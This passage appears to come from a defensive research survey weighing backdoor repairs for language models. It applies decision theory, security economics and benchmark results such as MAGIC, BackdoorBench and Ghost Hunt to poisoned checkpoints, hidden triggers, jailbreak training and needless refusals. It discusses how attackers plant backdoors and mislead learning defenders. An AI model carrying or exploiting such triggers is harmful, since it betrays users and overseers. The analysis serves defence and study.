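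In the 16-machine game, Rahman and colleagues also compared the plan with the best average score over the six levels of rationality to the plan with the best worst-case score. The two plans were almost identical, with the same average score (−77.22) and the same worst score (−77.37). The choice of objective made no practical difference, probably because the attackers they considered did similar amounts of damage.

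### Choosing the repair at random

A defender can also commit to probabilities, for instance by announcing that they will replace a random one in seven suspicious models and use broad unlearning on the rest. Suppose making a hidden trigger subtracts 25 from the attacker's gain. The best single repair is then replacement, with a loss of 30. If the defender uses broad unlearning with probability q and replacement otherwise, the attacker expects to gain 2q − 1 from a simple trigger and 30q − 25 from a hidden one. The attacker does better with the simple trigger when q is below 6/7. With q just under 6/7, the defender's expected loss is about 12 × 6/7 + 30 × 1/7 ≈ 14.6, less than half the loss from always replacing the model.

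Randomising can help only if the attacker responds to the probabilities and not to the draw itself, as *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) explains for network monitoring. If the attacker could see the draw first, they would plant a hidden trigger whenever the defender drew broad unlearning, and the average loss would be 38.6. Someone who publishes a poisoned checkpoint has to choose the attack before the defender draws a repair, so the condition plausibly holds for backdoors.

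At exactly 6/7, the attacker is indifferent between the two triggers, and the defender loses either 14.6 or 38.6 depending on which one the attacker picks. Using broad unlearning two thirds of the time is safer. The expected loss is then 18, and the attacker still prefers the simple trigger whenever the hidden trigger's cost is above about 19.7. This suits the defender who thinks that cost is between 20 and 40, because broad unlearning alone would lose 24.6 on average.

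The defender also has to carry out whichever repair the random draw selects. When the draw selects replacement, the attacker has probably already planted a simple trigger, and broad unlearning would lose only 12, so switching to it is tempting. A defender who switches will lose the benefit of randomising once attackers find out.

In the zero-sum version of the example, where the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, randomising doesn't help, because replacement loses less against a hidden trigger than any mixture would. More generally, *Where to Hide the Traps* (2026) notes that a player who can randomise does equally well in a zero-sum game whether or not they have to commit publicly first. Commitment helps in the example only because the attacker wants something other than to maximise the defender's loss.

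Randomness can be essential when the defender retrains on data that may be poisoned. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who sees the training data and the example the model will have to classify, and can then change a fraction η of the data. In this setting, the learner may have no rule available that fits the data perfectly.

Predicting a fair coin shows the difficulty. In 10,000 tosses, heads and tails usually differ by less than 200, so an attacker who changes 1% of the tosses can nearly always decide which is in the majority. A learner that predicts the majority will then be wrong nearly every time. Earlier work showed that an attacker can do something similar to any deterministic learner. A randomised learner can make its prediction change only slightly when the data change slightly.

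Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the best randomised learner's error exceeds the best achievable without poisoning by roughly √(dη), where d is the VC dimension. The guarantee holds even if the attacker sees the learner's random numbers before poisoning the data, because the attacker must fix the underlying distribution before seeing them. The bound isn't useful for a large neural network, because d is so large that the bound exceeds 1 for any realistic η.

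### Learning from repeated attacks

Bollini and colleagues show how hard it can be for a defender to learn attackers' payoffs by observing repeated attacks. Their defender starts without knowing the payoffs or how common each type of attacker is, and sees only the attack in each round. In some games, the defender's total shortfall relative to the best fixed commitment grows exponentially with B, the number of bits needed to write down the attackers' payoffs. It can reach the order of 2^(2B), or 2^64 for 32-bit numbers.

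The proof uses a case where only a small set of commitments is good and a huge number are useless. The attacker responds the same way to every commitment outside the set, so these responses don't help the defender find the good ones. Real attackers may be much easier to learn about than the attacker in the proof.

If the defender also learns each attacker's type afterwards, the total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. For backdoors, the defender would have to find out who planted each one and what kind of attacker they were, but most defenders can't be sure of noticing the attack at all.

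An attacker can also mislead a defender who is learning. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds, but the attacker gains 3 from A and only 1 from B. If the defender knows these payoffs, it guards A three quarters of the time, and the attacker gains 0.75 on average. If the attacker behaves as though A were also worth only 1, the defender learns to split the guard's time equally. The attacker's average gain then rises to 1.5, and the defender's expected loss doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

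Gan and colleagues prove that in games of this kind, it is always optimal for the attacker to steer the defender towards the worst-case strategy, which the defender could have calculated without observing anyone. They recommend that the defender commit to a rule for using what it learns. In the example, if the defender guards B 49% of the time instead of 50%, an attacker who wants to keep up the pretence has to attack B and gains only 0.51.

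The theorem covers guards and targets, and in the repair example the attacker profits from a different lie. An attacker who never plants hidden triggers may persuade the defender that no attacker has the resources to plant them. The defender loses 12 against a simple trigger with either the patch or broad unlearning, but loses less on clean models with the patch, and so would go back to patching. The attacker would then gain 9 from each simple trigger instead of 1.

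### Training against a simulated attacker

Some recent methods build a game into the repair itself. Ding and Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Strategic Machine Unlearning in Backdoor Mitigation*, have the defender remove the influence of suspicious training examples over several rounds, while a "virtual attacker" tries to keep the backdoor working. They score each training example i by

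sᵢ = (∇ backdoor loss)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the loss on that example and H here is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A high score means that removing the example should weaken the backdoor. The method picks high-scoring examples, adjusts the model to approximate never having trained on them, and updates how it weights the remaining examples.

On CIFAR-10 with a white-square trigger, ten rounds cut the attack success rate from 92.3% to 1.7%, while accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.3%. Without the updates to the weighting, the most game-like part of the method, the rate was 3.0%. Removing images at random still lowered the rate to 7.5%, so most of the improvement apparently doesn't depend on the game or even on finding the poisoned images. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the training set, about 2,500 images, and the method removed only 500.

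The attacker model is also a poor match for a hidden backdoor. The defender must already know the trigger, because calculating the scores requires inputs that contain it. The virtual attacker also moves after each repair, whereas someone who has published a poisoned checkpoint can't change it. Ding and Liu did test attackers who adapt their triggers over three rounds, and they report attack success rates roughly 40% to 55% lower than after retraining with the same computing budget. That test resembles defending against repeated attacks more than repairing a single model.

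*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models, but against jailbreaks instead of planted triggers. Two models take turns training. One learns to rewrite harmful requests to get past refusals, and the other learns to refuse them while still answering harmless requests. In each exchange, the attacker moves first and the defender sees the prompt before answering.

For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the defence cut the success rate of WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts from 36.5% to 2.3%. It was much weaker against attacks that unfold over several messages, where at least one of ten attempts succeeded for 85.4% of harmful requests, down from 94.9%.

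Wen and colleagues also trained the same model without an attacker and with one that never changed. The table shows percentages on four tests.

| Training | Jailbreak success | Answers harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | Answers ordinary harmless prompts | Preferred to GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 33.7 |
| No attacker | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 34.5 |
| Fixed attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
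| Learning attacker | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |

On this jailbreak test, the learning attacker produced a less secure model than the fixed attacker did, but the model kept far more of its usefulness. A defender who weights harm heavily might therefore prefer the fixed attacker, even though the learning attacker is a better model of an adaptive opponent.

Wen and colleagues prove that at the game's equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt is safe, provided a safe refusal is always available. This would include prompts with a hidden trigger, but training only approximates the equilibrium, and the attacking model may never write the trigger.

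## What does security economics say about how much protection to buy?

The defender in the running example chooses one of three repairs, but real repairs often come in degrees. A defender can train for longer, cover more kinds of trigger or delete more neurons, and each step gives up a little more capability for a little less risk. For more than twenty years, security economists have studied when to stop buying protection. Their best-known result is that a firm should usually spend much less on security than it would expect to lose without that security.

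### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, model a firm deciding how much to spend on protecting some information. If the firm spends nothing, an attack succeeds with probability v. Spending z lowers this to S(z). D is the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks at all, which the firm can't change. The firm chooses z to minimise

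z + S(z) × D

They assume that S falls smoothly, that each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before, and that no amount of money lowers it to zero. The firm should stop spending when −S′(z) × D = 1, where the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb solve this for two families of functions:

S(z) = v / (αz + 1)^β, with β at least 1

S(z) = v^(αz + 1)

Here α and β measure how effective the spending is. In both families, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e (about 37%) of vD, the expected loss with no spending, and often much less. In the first family with β = 1, it never exceeds 25% of vD.

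A defender repairing a model can measure both spending and harm in points of capability. Suppose the only danger is a hidden trigger that exists with probability 0.1 and would do 60 points of harm, and that giving up z points lowers the remaining risk to 0.1/(1 + z). The defender then minimises z + 6/(1 + z). The best choice is z = √6 − 1 ≈ 1.45, about 24% of the expected loss of 6. The total loss falls from 6 to 3.9. Other probabilities give these results:

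| Probability of a hidden trigger | Expected harm without repair | Capability to give up | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 6 | 1.45 | 24% |
| 25% | 15 | 2.87 | 19% |
| 100% | 60 | 6.75 | 11% |

A worst-case defender acts as if the trigger were certain, so they would give up 6.75 points. If the true probability is 10%, their expected loss is 7.5, which is worse than doing nothing.

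Mistakes in the prior matter less when the repair is adjustable. A defender who estimates the probability at 10% when it is actually 25% gives up 1.45 points instead of 2.87, which increases their expected loss by only 0.8. With three fixed repairs, a similar mistake can lead the defender to choose the wrong one.

In the second family, the firm should spend nothing if v is very low or very high. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, spending is worthwhile only when v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Above that range, protection lowers the risk too slowly to be worth buying. A defender whose checkpoint comes from a source known for poisoned models may be in that position, and should consider replacing the model instead of patching it.

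### Why 37% is not a safe ceiling

*Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later paper on the model, reports that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the 37% result to many other functions. A short argument shows when it holds. Suppose each extra point of spending removes no larger a fraction of the remaining risk than the point before. Let s be the fraction of the original risk that remains at the best amount, z*. The average rate at which spending has reduced the logarithm of the risk, −ln(s)/z*, is then at least the rate at z* itself, which the stopping condition sets at 1/(s × vD). Rearranging gives

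z* ≤ −s ln(s) × vD

and −s ln(s) is never more than 1/e.

The bound can fail when later spending removes a larger fraction of the remaining risk than earlier spending. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* studies functions of the form v(1 − z/b)^k, which reach zero once the firm has spent b. If k is just above 2 and b is close to the expected loss, vD, the best amount to spend is almost 50% of that loss. Willemson then adjusts the end of the curve so that the risk never quite reaches zero and the function satisfies all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions. If the second derivative of S doesn't have to be continuous, k can be closer to 1 and the share can approach 100%. With k = 1.1, for example, it can reach 79%.

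Backdoor repair could plausibly violate the bound too. Bouger and colleagues found that the attack success rate often stayed high as training continued and then dropped sharply. Suppose a repair has no effect on the backdoor until it has reduced capability by 5 points, and then removes the backdoor completely. A defender who expects 6 points of harm should give up all 5 points of capability, which is equal to 83% of the expected harm. If the threshold were 7 points, the defender should give up nothing. Stopping halfway is the worst option in both cases, because it reduces capability without reducing the risk.

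The model also assumes that the firm already has some security in place and pays no new fixed costs. In the example with an adjustable repair, the best repair saves 2.1 points compared with doing nothing, so it would not be worth starting if it had a fixed cost above 2.1. With a fixed cost just below that, the repair's total cost would be about 59% of the expected harm.

Whatever the shape of S, an expected-case defender should never give up more for protection than the expected harm it could prevent. In the running example, the light patch leaves 8 points of expected harm, and broad unlearning reduces capability by 8 points more than the patch does. Broad unlearning would therefore have to remove all of the remaining harm to break even, but it removes only 4.6 points.

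Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses, because a firm facing ruin wouldn't be neutral about risk, and they leave out the attacker's response. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also chooses how much to invest, and finds that the defender should generally spend substantially more than the original model recommends. The best decision can also jump as the system's initial vulnerability changes, so a defender can't safely treat 37% of the expected loss as a budget limit.

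### Waiting to see which weakness attackers use

A defender may know how much to spend but not which weakness to fix. Böhme and Moore (2010) address this in *The Iterated Weakest Link*. Their defender faces 25 possible attacks and can pay to block each one. The defender knows what the defences cost but has only a rough idea of what each attack would cost the attacker. In each round:

1. The defender decides which attacks to block.
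2. The attacker, who knows the true costs, uses the cheapest unblocked attack if it is profitable.
3. The defender sees which attack it was and can block it in the next round.

Böhme and Moore compare this with a defender who must choose every defence at the start. The return in the table is the net benefit as a percentage of security spending.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences, one chance | Rounds with an attack | Return | Initial defences, repeated chances | Rounds with an attack | Return |
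|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | None | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | None | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

At an uncertainty of 1, a defender who can wait blocks three fewer attacks at the start than one with only one chance to invest. They suffer more attacks but get a much better return, because they learn from each attack where to spend next. At an uncertainty of 4, the defender with only one chance buys no protection, while the one who can respond later still finds it worthwhile to block seven attacks. A security breach is therefore not always evidence of carelessness. However, if defences require a large, unrecoverable investment, moderate uncertainty justifies more protection at the start.

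British payment cards show how attackers move from one weakness to the next. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell. Criminals switched to foreign cash machines and to purchases that didn't require the physical card, faster than the banks had expected. Many banks later issued devices that check PINs for online payments.

A defender could treat a suspicious model in the same way by applying the light patch, monitoring the model, and training away any trigger that someone reports. Gao and colleagues found that Patcher could train away several backdoors in turn. Suppose the second repair reduces capability by 3 more points, and a tenth of the hidden trigger's 60 units of harm happens before anyone reports it. The loss against a hidden trigger is then 2 + 6 + 3 = 11 instead of 62, and the expected loss under the original prior falls from 10.0 to 4.9. A worst-case defender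 would also prefer this plan to replacement if they were sure to catch the trigger before about 42% of the harm had happened.

Waiting fails if the first use of the trigger does all the harm and no one can undo it. It also fails if the backdoor leaves no trace. An agent that sometimes writes subtly insecure code might never prompt a bug report that leads back to the trigger. If the chance of noticing a hidden trigger in time is below about 63%, waiting has a higher expected loss than replacement. Böhme and Moore's model doesn't cover backdoors that go unnoticed, because it assumes every attack reveals the weakness it used. An attacker who expects defenders to wait would have a reason to choose backdoors that are hard to notice.

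### Attackers who need to make a profit

Worst-case planning assumes that if an attack would work, someone will use it. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that this assumption predicts far more harm than internet users suffer. Many people neglect basic precautions, yet most appear unharmed each year. An attacker may be able to get into someone's bank account by finding out their dog's name, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth. An attack on many people has to be profitable on average, not just for some of the victims.

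Herley developed the argument in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. If two billion people use the internet and there are two million attackers, there are a thousand users for each attacker, so attackers can't persistently target most people individually. Some attacks, such as mass phishing emails, take little extra effort for each additional victim. Others require substantial effort for each victim, so the attacker has to find people worth that effort.

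Picking out worthwhile victims is harder than it seems. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to pay off. The attacker must find signs that are about 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else. For comparison, the mammogram figures Herley cites imply that a positive result is about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. An attacker who gets into an account may still fail to get the money, because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers. Even large operations can earn little. One botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

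Herley concludes that everyone should defend against attacks that can reach many victims with little extra effort. Defenders can give less attention to attacks that take effort for each victim, especially if good victims are rare, hard to identify or hard to make money from.

This argument could help a defender set a prior over backdoors. Publishing a poisoned checkpoint scales well, because a thousand downloads take the attacker little more effort than one. Whether the rest of the attack scales depends on the trigger. The file-path trigger that Hu and colleagues tested can activate on a victim's machine without further effort from the attacker. A secret phrase that someone has to type into a particular company's chatbot is much less convenient, since the attacker must first find out which companies use the model. A defender worried mainly about ordinary criminals should therefore give more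 weight to triggers that occur naturally and to behaviour that makes money directly, such as stealing passwords.

Düzgün's scan weakly supports this picture. It found ordinary malware, which is probably easier to build than a learned backdoor, but it would have missed learned backdoors. But attack costs can fall. If AI agents can research victims cheaply, some attacks that used to need human effort for each victim may start to scale.

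### Claims that no observation can refute

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, also questions how security experts justify their advice. An attack can show that a system is insecure, but nothing we observe can show that it is secure, because an attack might still come later. No one can therefore refute the claim that a precaution is necessary, since that would require showing that a system is secure without it. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the claim that a longer one is necessary.

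As a result, new attacks can justify adding precautions to the list, but no observation can justify removing any. The list may eventually become impossible to follow. For example, someone with 100 accounts who follows the advice to use a different password for each, with 40 random bits per password, has to remember 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of π.

A worst-case defender's uncertainty set can grow in the same way. When researchers publish a new backdoor, the defender adds it to the set, and using the model without incident, for however long, does not justify removing it. If the defender tries to guard against everything in the set, repairs will tend to reduce the model's capability more as the set grows.

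Claims of improvement have a similar problem. A precaution may seem useless because the main defence hasn't failed yet, because attackers found an easier route, or because attacks are rare. Suppose a repair halves the rate of backdoor incidents from 1 in 1,000 deployments to 1 in 2,000. Under standard statistical assumptions, researchers would need to follow about 47,000 deployments with the repair and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

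Herley's solution is to state the conditions under which the precaution should make a visible difference. Someone repairing a model can do this more easily than someone giving advice about passwords, because researchers can plant backdoors on purpose. For example, a single set of experiments could refute the claim that broad unlearning reduces the success rate of three-word triggers to below 5% in a given model. Such experiments can justify the choice of repair, but they can't justify the prior because they don't measure how often attackers use these triggers.

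Herley accepts that claims of sufficiency are testable, so the criticism doesn't apply to everything a worst-case defender might claim. If a defender claims that a repair keeps the loss below 30 for every attack in a specified set, one attack from the set that causes a loss of 30 or more refutes the claim. But the claim that the set must include a particular attack can't be tested.

### Attackers who don't need to make a profit

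The argument from profit is weakest when the attacker doesn't care about money. A state that wants access to one government agency can publish a poisoned model, let thousands of irrelevant users download it, and succeed if the agency is among them. An attacker who wants to cause damage once also doesn't need a method that works repeatedly. Herley limits the profit argument to financial crime and, in the abstract of *Security, Cybercrime and Scale*, accepts that defending against every possible attack is appropriate in high-assurance settings.

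Some criminals can also profit from targeted attacks. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that this requires victims' value to be visible and highly concentrated, so that the attacker can identify the few worth the effort. AI deployments may meet both conditions more often than home computers do. A few agents can run commands on production servers while most models only write text, and companies sometimes announce which model they use.

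The type of deployment therefore matters more than the average rate of attack. A hobbyist who uses a downloaded model to write stories has little reason to plan for a state-backed attacker. But a company whose agent can change a power grid's software isn't a typical target, so it can't assume it's safe just because most users escape harm.

### When someone else suffers the harm

So far, the defender's loss has included all of the harm from a remaining backdoor. In practice, a developer that repairs a model before release may lose customers if the repair makes the model less capable, while users and other people suffer most of the harm if the repair fails. Economists call such harm to others an externality.

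If the developer bears a share φ of the harm, its own loss is C(θ) + φλH(θ, a), which is the same as lowering the harm weight from λ to φλ. In the running example with λ = 1, a developer with a worst-case objective replaces the model only if it bears more than 67% of the harm, and applies the light patch if it bears less than 27%. A developer with an expected-case objective applies the light patch whatever its share.

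A developer that bears none of the harm picks the light patch under all three objectives, because only lost capability matters to it. It would do even better by not repairing the model at all. Planning for the worst case doesn't change this, because even the worst attack does little damage to the developer.

Externalities don't change which of the three repairs an expected-case developer chooses, because the patch is already the best of them when φ is 100%. They do matter with the adjustable repair from earlier. If the developer bears half the harm, it gives up 0.73 points of capability instead of 1.45, and if it bears a sixth or less, it gives up nothing.

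Competition may make this worse. Customers can compare benchmark scores but can't easily see whether a model has a backdoor, so a developer that gives up two benchmark points to remove a backdoor may look worse than its competitors.

Externalities also weaken the case for waiting. A developer that waits for bug reports relies on the first people harmed to find the trigger. Böhme and Moore note that their model counts only the defender's own costs, so a strategy that suits the defender may still warrant public intervention.

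Liability could make the developer bear more of the harm, but only if victims can trace that harm to the backdoor. If they can trace it in one case out of four and recover the full damage each time, the developer bears 25% of the harm. In the running example, even a developer who plans for the worst case would then choose the light patch. Courts could award four times the damage to make up for the untraced cases, but they would need to know how many cases go untraced.

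A legal minimum standard for repairs would avoid the need to trace each harm. But it would need a way to drop requirements that prove useless, or it could grow like the password advice that Herley criticises. A regulator could reduce this risk by stating in advance which test results on deliberately planted backdoors would justify removing a requirement.

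## How much capability does each objective give up?

A repair can only make a clean model worse, so the capability it removes from a clean model is a fair measure of what a defender gives up for caution. In the running example, the expected-case defender chooses the light patch, which removes 2 points, and the worst-case defender chooses replacement, which removes 30. A defender using minimax regret chooses broad unlearning, which removes 10. A defender who finds a 30-point loss too large and the patch too weak needs to know how much safety they gain for each extra point of capability they give up.

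### Buying protection by degrees

Early robust optimisation guarded against every uncertain number taking its worst value at once. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim let the planner decide how many bad values to guard against. Suppose a plan x has to keep the sum of aⱼxⱼ below a limit b. The planner's estimate of each aⱼ is āⱼ, which could be wrong by up to âⱼ. With a budget of Γ, the plan must satisfy

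the sum over j of āⱼxⱼ + max over sets S of at most Γ numbers of the sum over j in S of âⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b

The planner trusts every estimate when Γ = 0 and guards against the full worst case when Γ equals n, the number of uncertain values. The price of robustness is how much worse the best plan becomes as Γ rises.

The plan always stays within the limit if at most Γ values go wrong. It will often hold even when more do, because some errors cancel out. If the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, the probability of breaking the limit is at most

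exp(−Γ² / 2n)

To push this below 1%, Γ has to be about three times the square root of n, which means guarding against 43 bad values out of 200, or 304 out of 10,000. With only ten uncertain values, it means guarding against nearly all of them, so the method saves little when a few large uncertainties dominate.

One of Bertsimas and Sim's examples is a knapsack problem, in which the planner picks the most valuable selection from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit. Each item's weight could be 10% higher or lower than expected. Guarding against every item being heavier than expected lowers the value of the selection by 5.5%. Setting Γ to 36.8 (the method allows fractions) lowers it by only 1.54%, less than a third as much. The chance of exceeding the limit is then at most 3.4% by the simple formula above, or at most 0.57% by a sharper version of the bound.

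In the portfolio experiment by Bertsimas and colleagues, the most cautious of the three methods used a set with this kind of budget. When the team altered the returns by up to 5%, that method's results barely changed, but the alterations severely distorted the results of the other two.

A company that has downloaded ten suspicious models could also set a budget by assuming that at most Γ of them have a hidden trigger. If it applies the same repair to all ten, the worst-case total loss, using the figures from the running example, is 20 + 60Γ for the patch, 100 + 30Γ for broad unlearning and 300 for replacement. The company should patch if Γ is 2 or less, use broad unlearning if Γ is from 3 to 6, and replace the models if Γ is 7 or more.

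The probability bound doesn't carry over to this case, though, because a hidden trigger has no favorable counterpart to offset it, and the models may not be independent. If all ten are copies of one checkpoint, a single backdoor compromises all of them, so the only sensible values of Γ are 0 and 10.

### Fixing the price first

Many organisations would find it easier to say how much capability they can spare than how many attacks to guard against. Berthold, Heller and Seidel (2022), in *The Concept of Inverse Robustness*, start from the price. Their planner solves

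max over x and W of V(W), subject to f(x, u) ≤ f* + ε and g(x, u) ≤ 0 for every scenario u in W

Here f is the cost of plan x, f* is the lowest cost achievable in the scenario the planner expects, and ε is the extra cost the planner will accept. The constraint g ≤ 0 says what the plan must achieve. W is the set of scenarios in which the plan meets this constraint and keeps the extra cost within ε, and V measures the size of that set. This problem always has a solution, because W can contain just the expected scenario, whereas an ordinary worst-case problem may have none.

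For model repair, f can be the lost capability and g the residual harm minus the most harm the defender will tolerate. The expected scenario is a clean model, where the patch loses 2 points of capability, so f* = 2. If the defender tolerates 30 units of harm, broad unlearning covers all three possibilities and loses 8 more points than the patch. If the defender tolerates only 20 units, broad unlearning no longer covers the hidden trigger, so the defender needs replacement, which loses 28 more points than the patch. In that case, allowing an extra loss between 8 and 28 points covers no possibility that the patch doesn't already cover.

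The defender still has to decide how to measure the size of W, which Berthold and colleagues acknowledge is not trivial. With a harm limit of 20, the patch covers two out of three attacks if V is the number of attacks covered, and 90% if V is their total probability under the original prior. The 90% figure, although it sounds more reassuring, depends on the same guessed 10% as the expected-case calculation.

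### Side-by-side tests of backdoor defences

These calculations need realistic figures for lost capability, but most papers compare a new defence with only a few rivals, on attacks its inventors chose. *BackdoorBench* (2024) was built to fix this for image classifiers, with common code for 20 attacks and 32 defences. It reports 11,492 evaluations of an attack against a defence, using four models, four datasets and five poisoning rates. Its developers warn that comparisons under different settings can lead to biased or even false conclusions.

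The benchmark's coverage is less complete than it appears from those numbers. An earlier version of *BackdoorBench*, from January 2024, reported the same 11,492 evaluations for 12 attacks and 16 defences, so the later total apparently leaves out many of the methods the developers had added to the code. Testing those 12 attacks against those 16 defences in every combination of settings would take 15,360 evaluations, more than the 11,492 reported. Before relying on the benchmark, a defender should check that it tested the relevant combination.

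Zhu and colleagues tested every method against the same eight attacks with the same clean data. The table below rearranges their averages to show how much capability is lost in each repair, which bears on the choice of objective. The last column gives the higher of the success rates (%) for two clean-label attacks, SIG and Narcissus. All other figures are in percentage points.

| Repair | What it guards against | Accuracy lost | Attack success removed | Accuracy lost per 10 points removed | Worse clean-label result |
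|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | One reconstructed trigger, assuming few labels have backdoors | 0.7 | 71.5 | 0.10 | 99.6 |
| I-BAU | The worst pattern of pixel changes | 3.1 | 65.8 | 0.47 | 99.7 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | The worst small changes to neurons | 4.1 | 84.3 | 0.49 | 97.5 |
| BI-BAU | The worst pattern of an assumed kind | 4.3 | 98.2 | 0.44 | 2.2 |

Neural Cleanse, which relies most on a belief about likely attackers, lost by far the least accuracy per point of attack success removed. The two methods with the clearest worst-case objectives lost more accuracy, but each left at least one attack working almost every time. A worst-case objective over the wrong set of cases can therefore reduce accuracy while providing very little protection.

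To apply the expected-case objective to these numbers, suppose that a point of attack success is as bad as a point of lost accuracy, that the eight attacks are equally likely, and that each repair reduces accuracy by the same amount in clean and backdoored models. An expected-case defender should then do nothing if the probability of an attack is below about 1%, use Neural Cleanse from there to about 13%, and use BI-BAU above that. A worst-case defender would choose BI-BAU at any probability, so the two objectives disagree only when the probability is below about 13%.

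The third assumption is the weakest. Zhu and colleagues repaired backdoored models, so their averages don't include the capability a defender loses by repairing a clean model. If attacks are rare, that is the loss that matters most.

### Lost reasoning and needless refusals

Accuracy on a fixed set of images is a reasonable summary of what an image classifier can do. But a language model does many different things, and safety training can damage one ability while improving another.

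In Wen and colleagues' jailbreak experiments, training without an attacker improved the model's scores on two tests of usefulness but halved how often it answered harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. A defender who ran only those two tests would have missed the drop.

Whether the training made the model less useful overall depends on who uses it. By the team's figures, the model answers more harmless prompts than before as long as fewer than about 10% of them look like jailbreaks. A company whose customers ask about recipes is probably below that threshold. If the customers are security researchers, half of all harmless prompts might look suspicious, and the share answered would fall from about 97% to 75%. The developer of a repair therefore can't measure lost capability once for everyone.

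Reasoning can suffer as well. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Tiansheng Huang and colleagues found that models trained to reason step by step became worse at reasoning after being taught to refuse harmful requests. Training on short, immediate refusals made the models safer than training on answers that reasoned about safety first, but it also damaged their reasoning more. A plausible explanation is that short refusals teach the model to reply without thinking.

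These experiments studied general safety training, not the removal of a planted trigger. But several backdoor repairs, including BEEAR and Patcher, also train a model to refuse, so their users should check for the same side effects.

### When the test misses the damage

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a fixed direction without changing its weights. They did the study because the sharing site Hugging Face hosts more than 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has edited out the model's tendency to refuse. Some have millions of downloads, and most come from individuals. The advertised edit changes a model's weights, so a user who finds a difference from the original can't tell whether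 it is that edit or a backdoor.

The team first built a steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents, but it worked no better than a random direction. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a real user wouldn't know the trigger.

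Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. This makes sense because a multiple-choice answer is usually a single letter, while a written answer needs hundreds of reasonable tokens in a row. If a repair made the model choose a bad token 0.5% of the time, for example, one-letter answers would be wrong slightly more often, but 78% of 300-token answers would contain at least one bad token.

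Many of the results suggesting that models lose little capability in backdoor repair come from multiple-choice tests, including the MMLU scores that Bouger and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues reported. A steady MMLU score is weaker evidence of an undamaged model than it seems. Those repairs may still have done as little damage as the scores suggest. Fine-tuning can damage a model in different ways from steering, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not use steering.

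Underestimating capability loss makes the defender favor heavier repairs. Suppose the defender's test detects only half of the lost capability under every repair. The measured loss is then C/2 + H, which ranks the repairs the same way as C + 2H, so the error is equivalent to doubling the harm weight λ. In the running example, the expected-case defender switches from the patch to broad unlearning, and the true expected loss rises from 10.0 to 13.4. A distributionally robust defender with r = 0.3 switches from broad unlearning to replacement, while the worst-case defender chooses replacement with or without the error.

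The mistake also affects the choice between objectives. On a clean model, the worst-case choice loses 28 points more than the expected-case choice, but this test would show a difference of 14. An organisation deciding whether it can accept the extra loss from planning for the worst would therefore underestimate that loss by half.

The error may well be larger for some options than for others. Ordinary benchmarks probably measure a replacement model well because it is an ordinary model, but a repaired model may have unusual damage that they weren't designed to find. If the test correctly measures the losses from the patch and replacement but misses more than 3.4 of the 10 points that broad unlearning loses, the expected-case defender will wrongly choose broad unlearning. A defender can reduce this risk by having people or another model grade long written answers from before and after the repair,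 including answers to harmless prompts that look dangerous.

### Weighting the best and worst cases

A defender who finds the worst-case objective too pessimistic, but doesn't trust a prior, can use a rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951. The defender picks a weight η between 0 and 1 and solves

min over θ of η × (the largest loss over a) + (1 − η) × (the smallest loss over a)

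At η = 1 this is the worst-case objective, and at η = 0 it is the best-case objective. In the running example, every repair does best on a clean model and worst against a hidden trigger. The scores, where lower is better, are 2 + 60η for the patch, 10 + 30η for broad unlearning and 30 for replacement. The patch is best when η is below about 0.27, broad unlearning is best between about 0.27 and 0.67, and replacement is best above that.

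The company with ten models had the same thresholds, because if three in ten models have a hidden trigger and the rest are clean, the average is the same as when η is 0.3.

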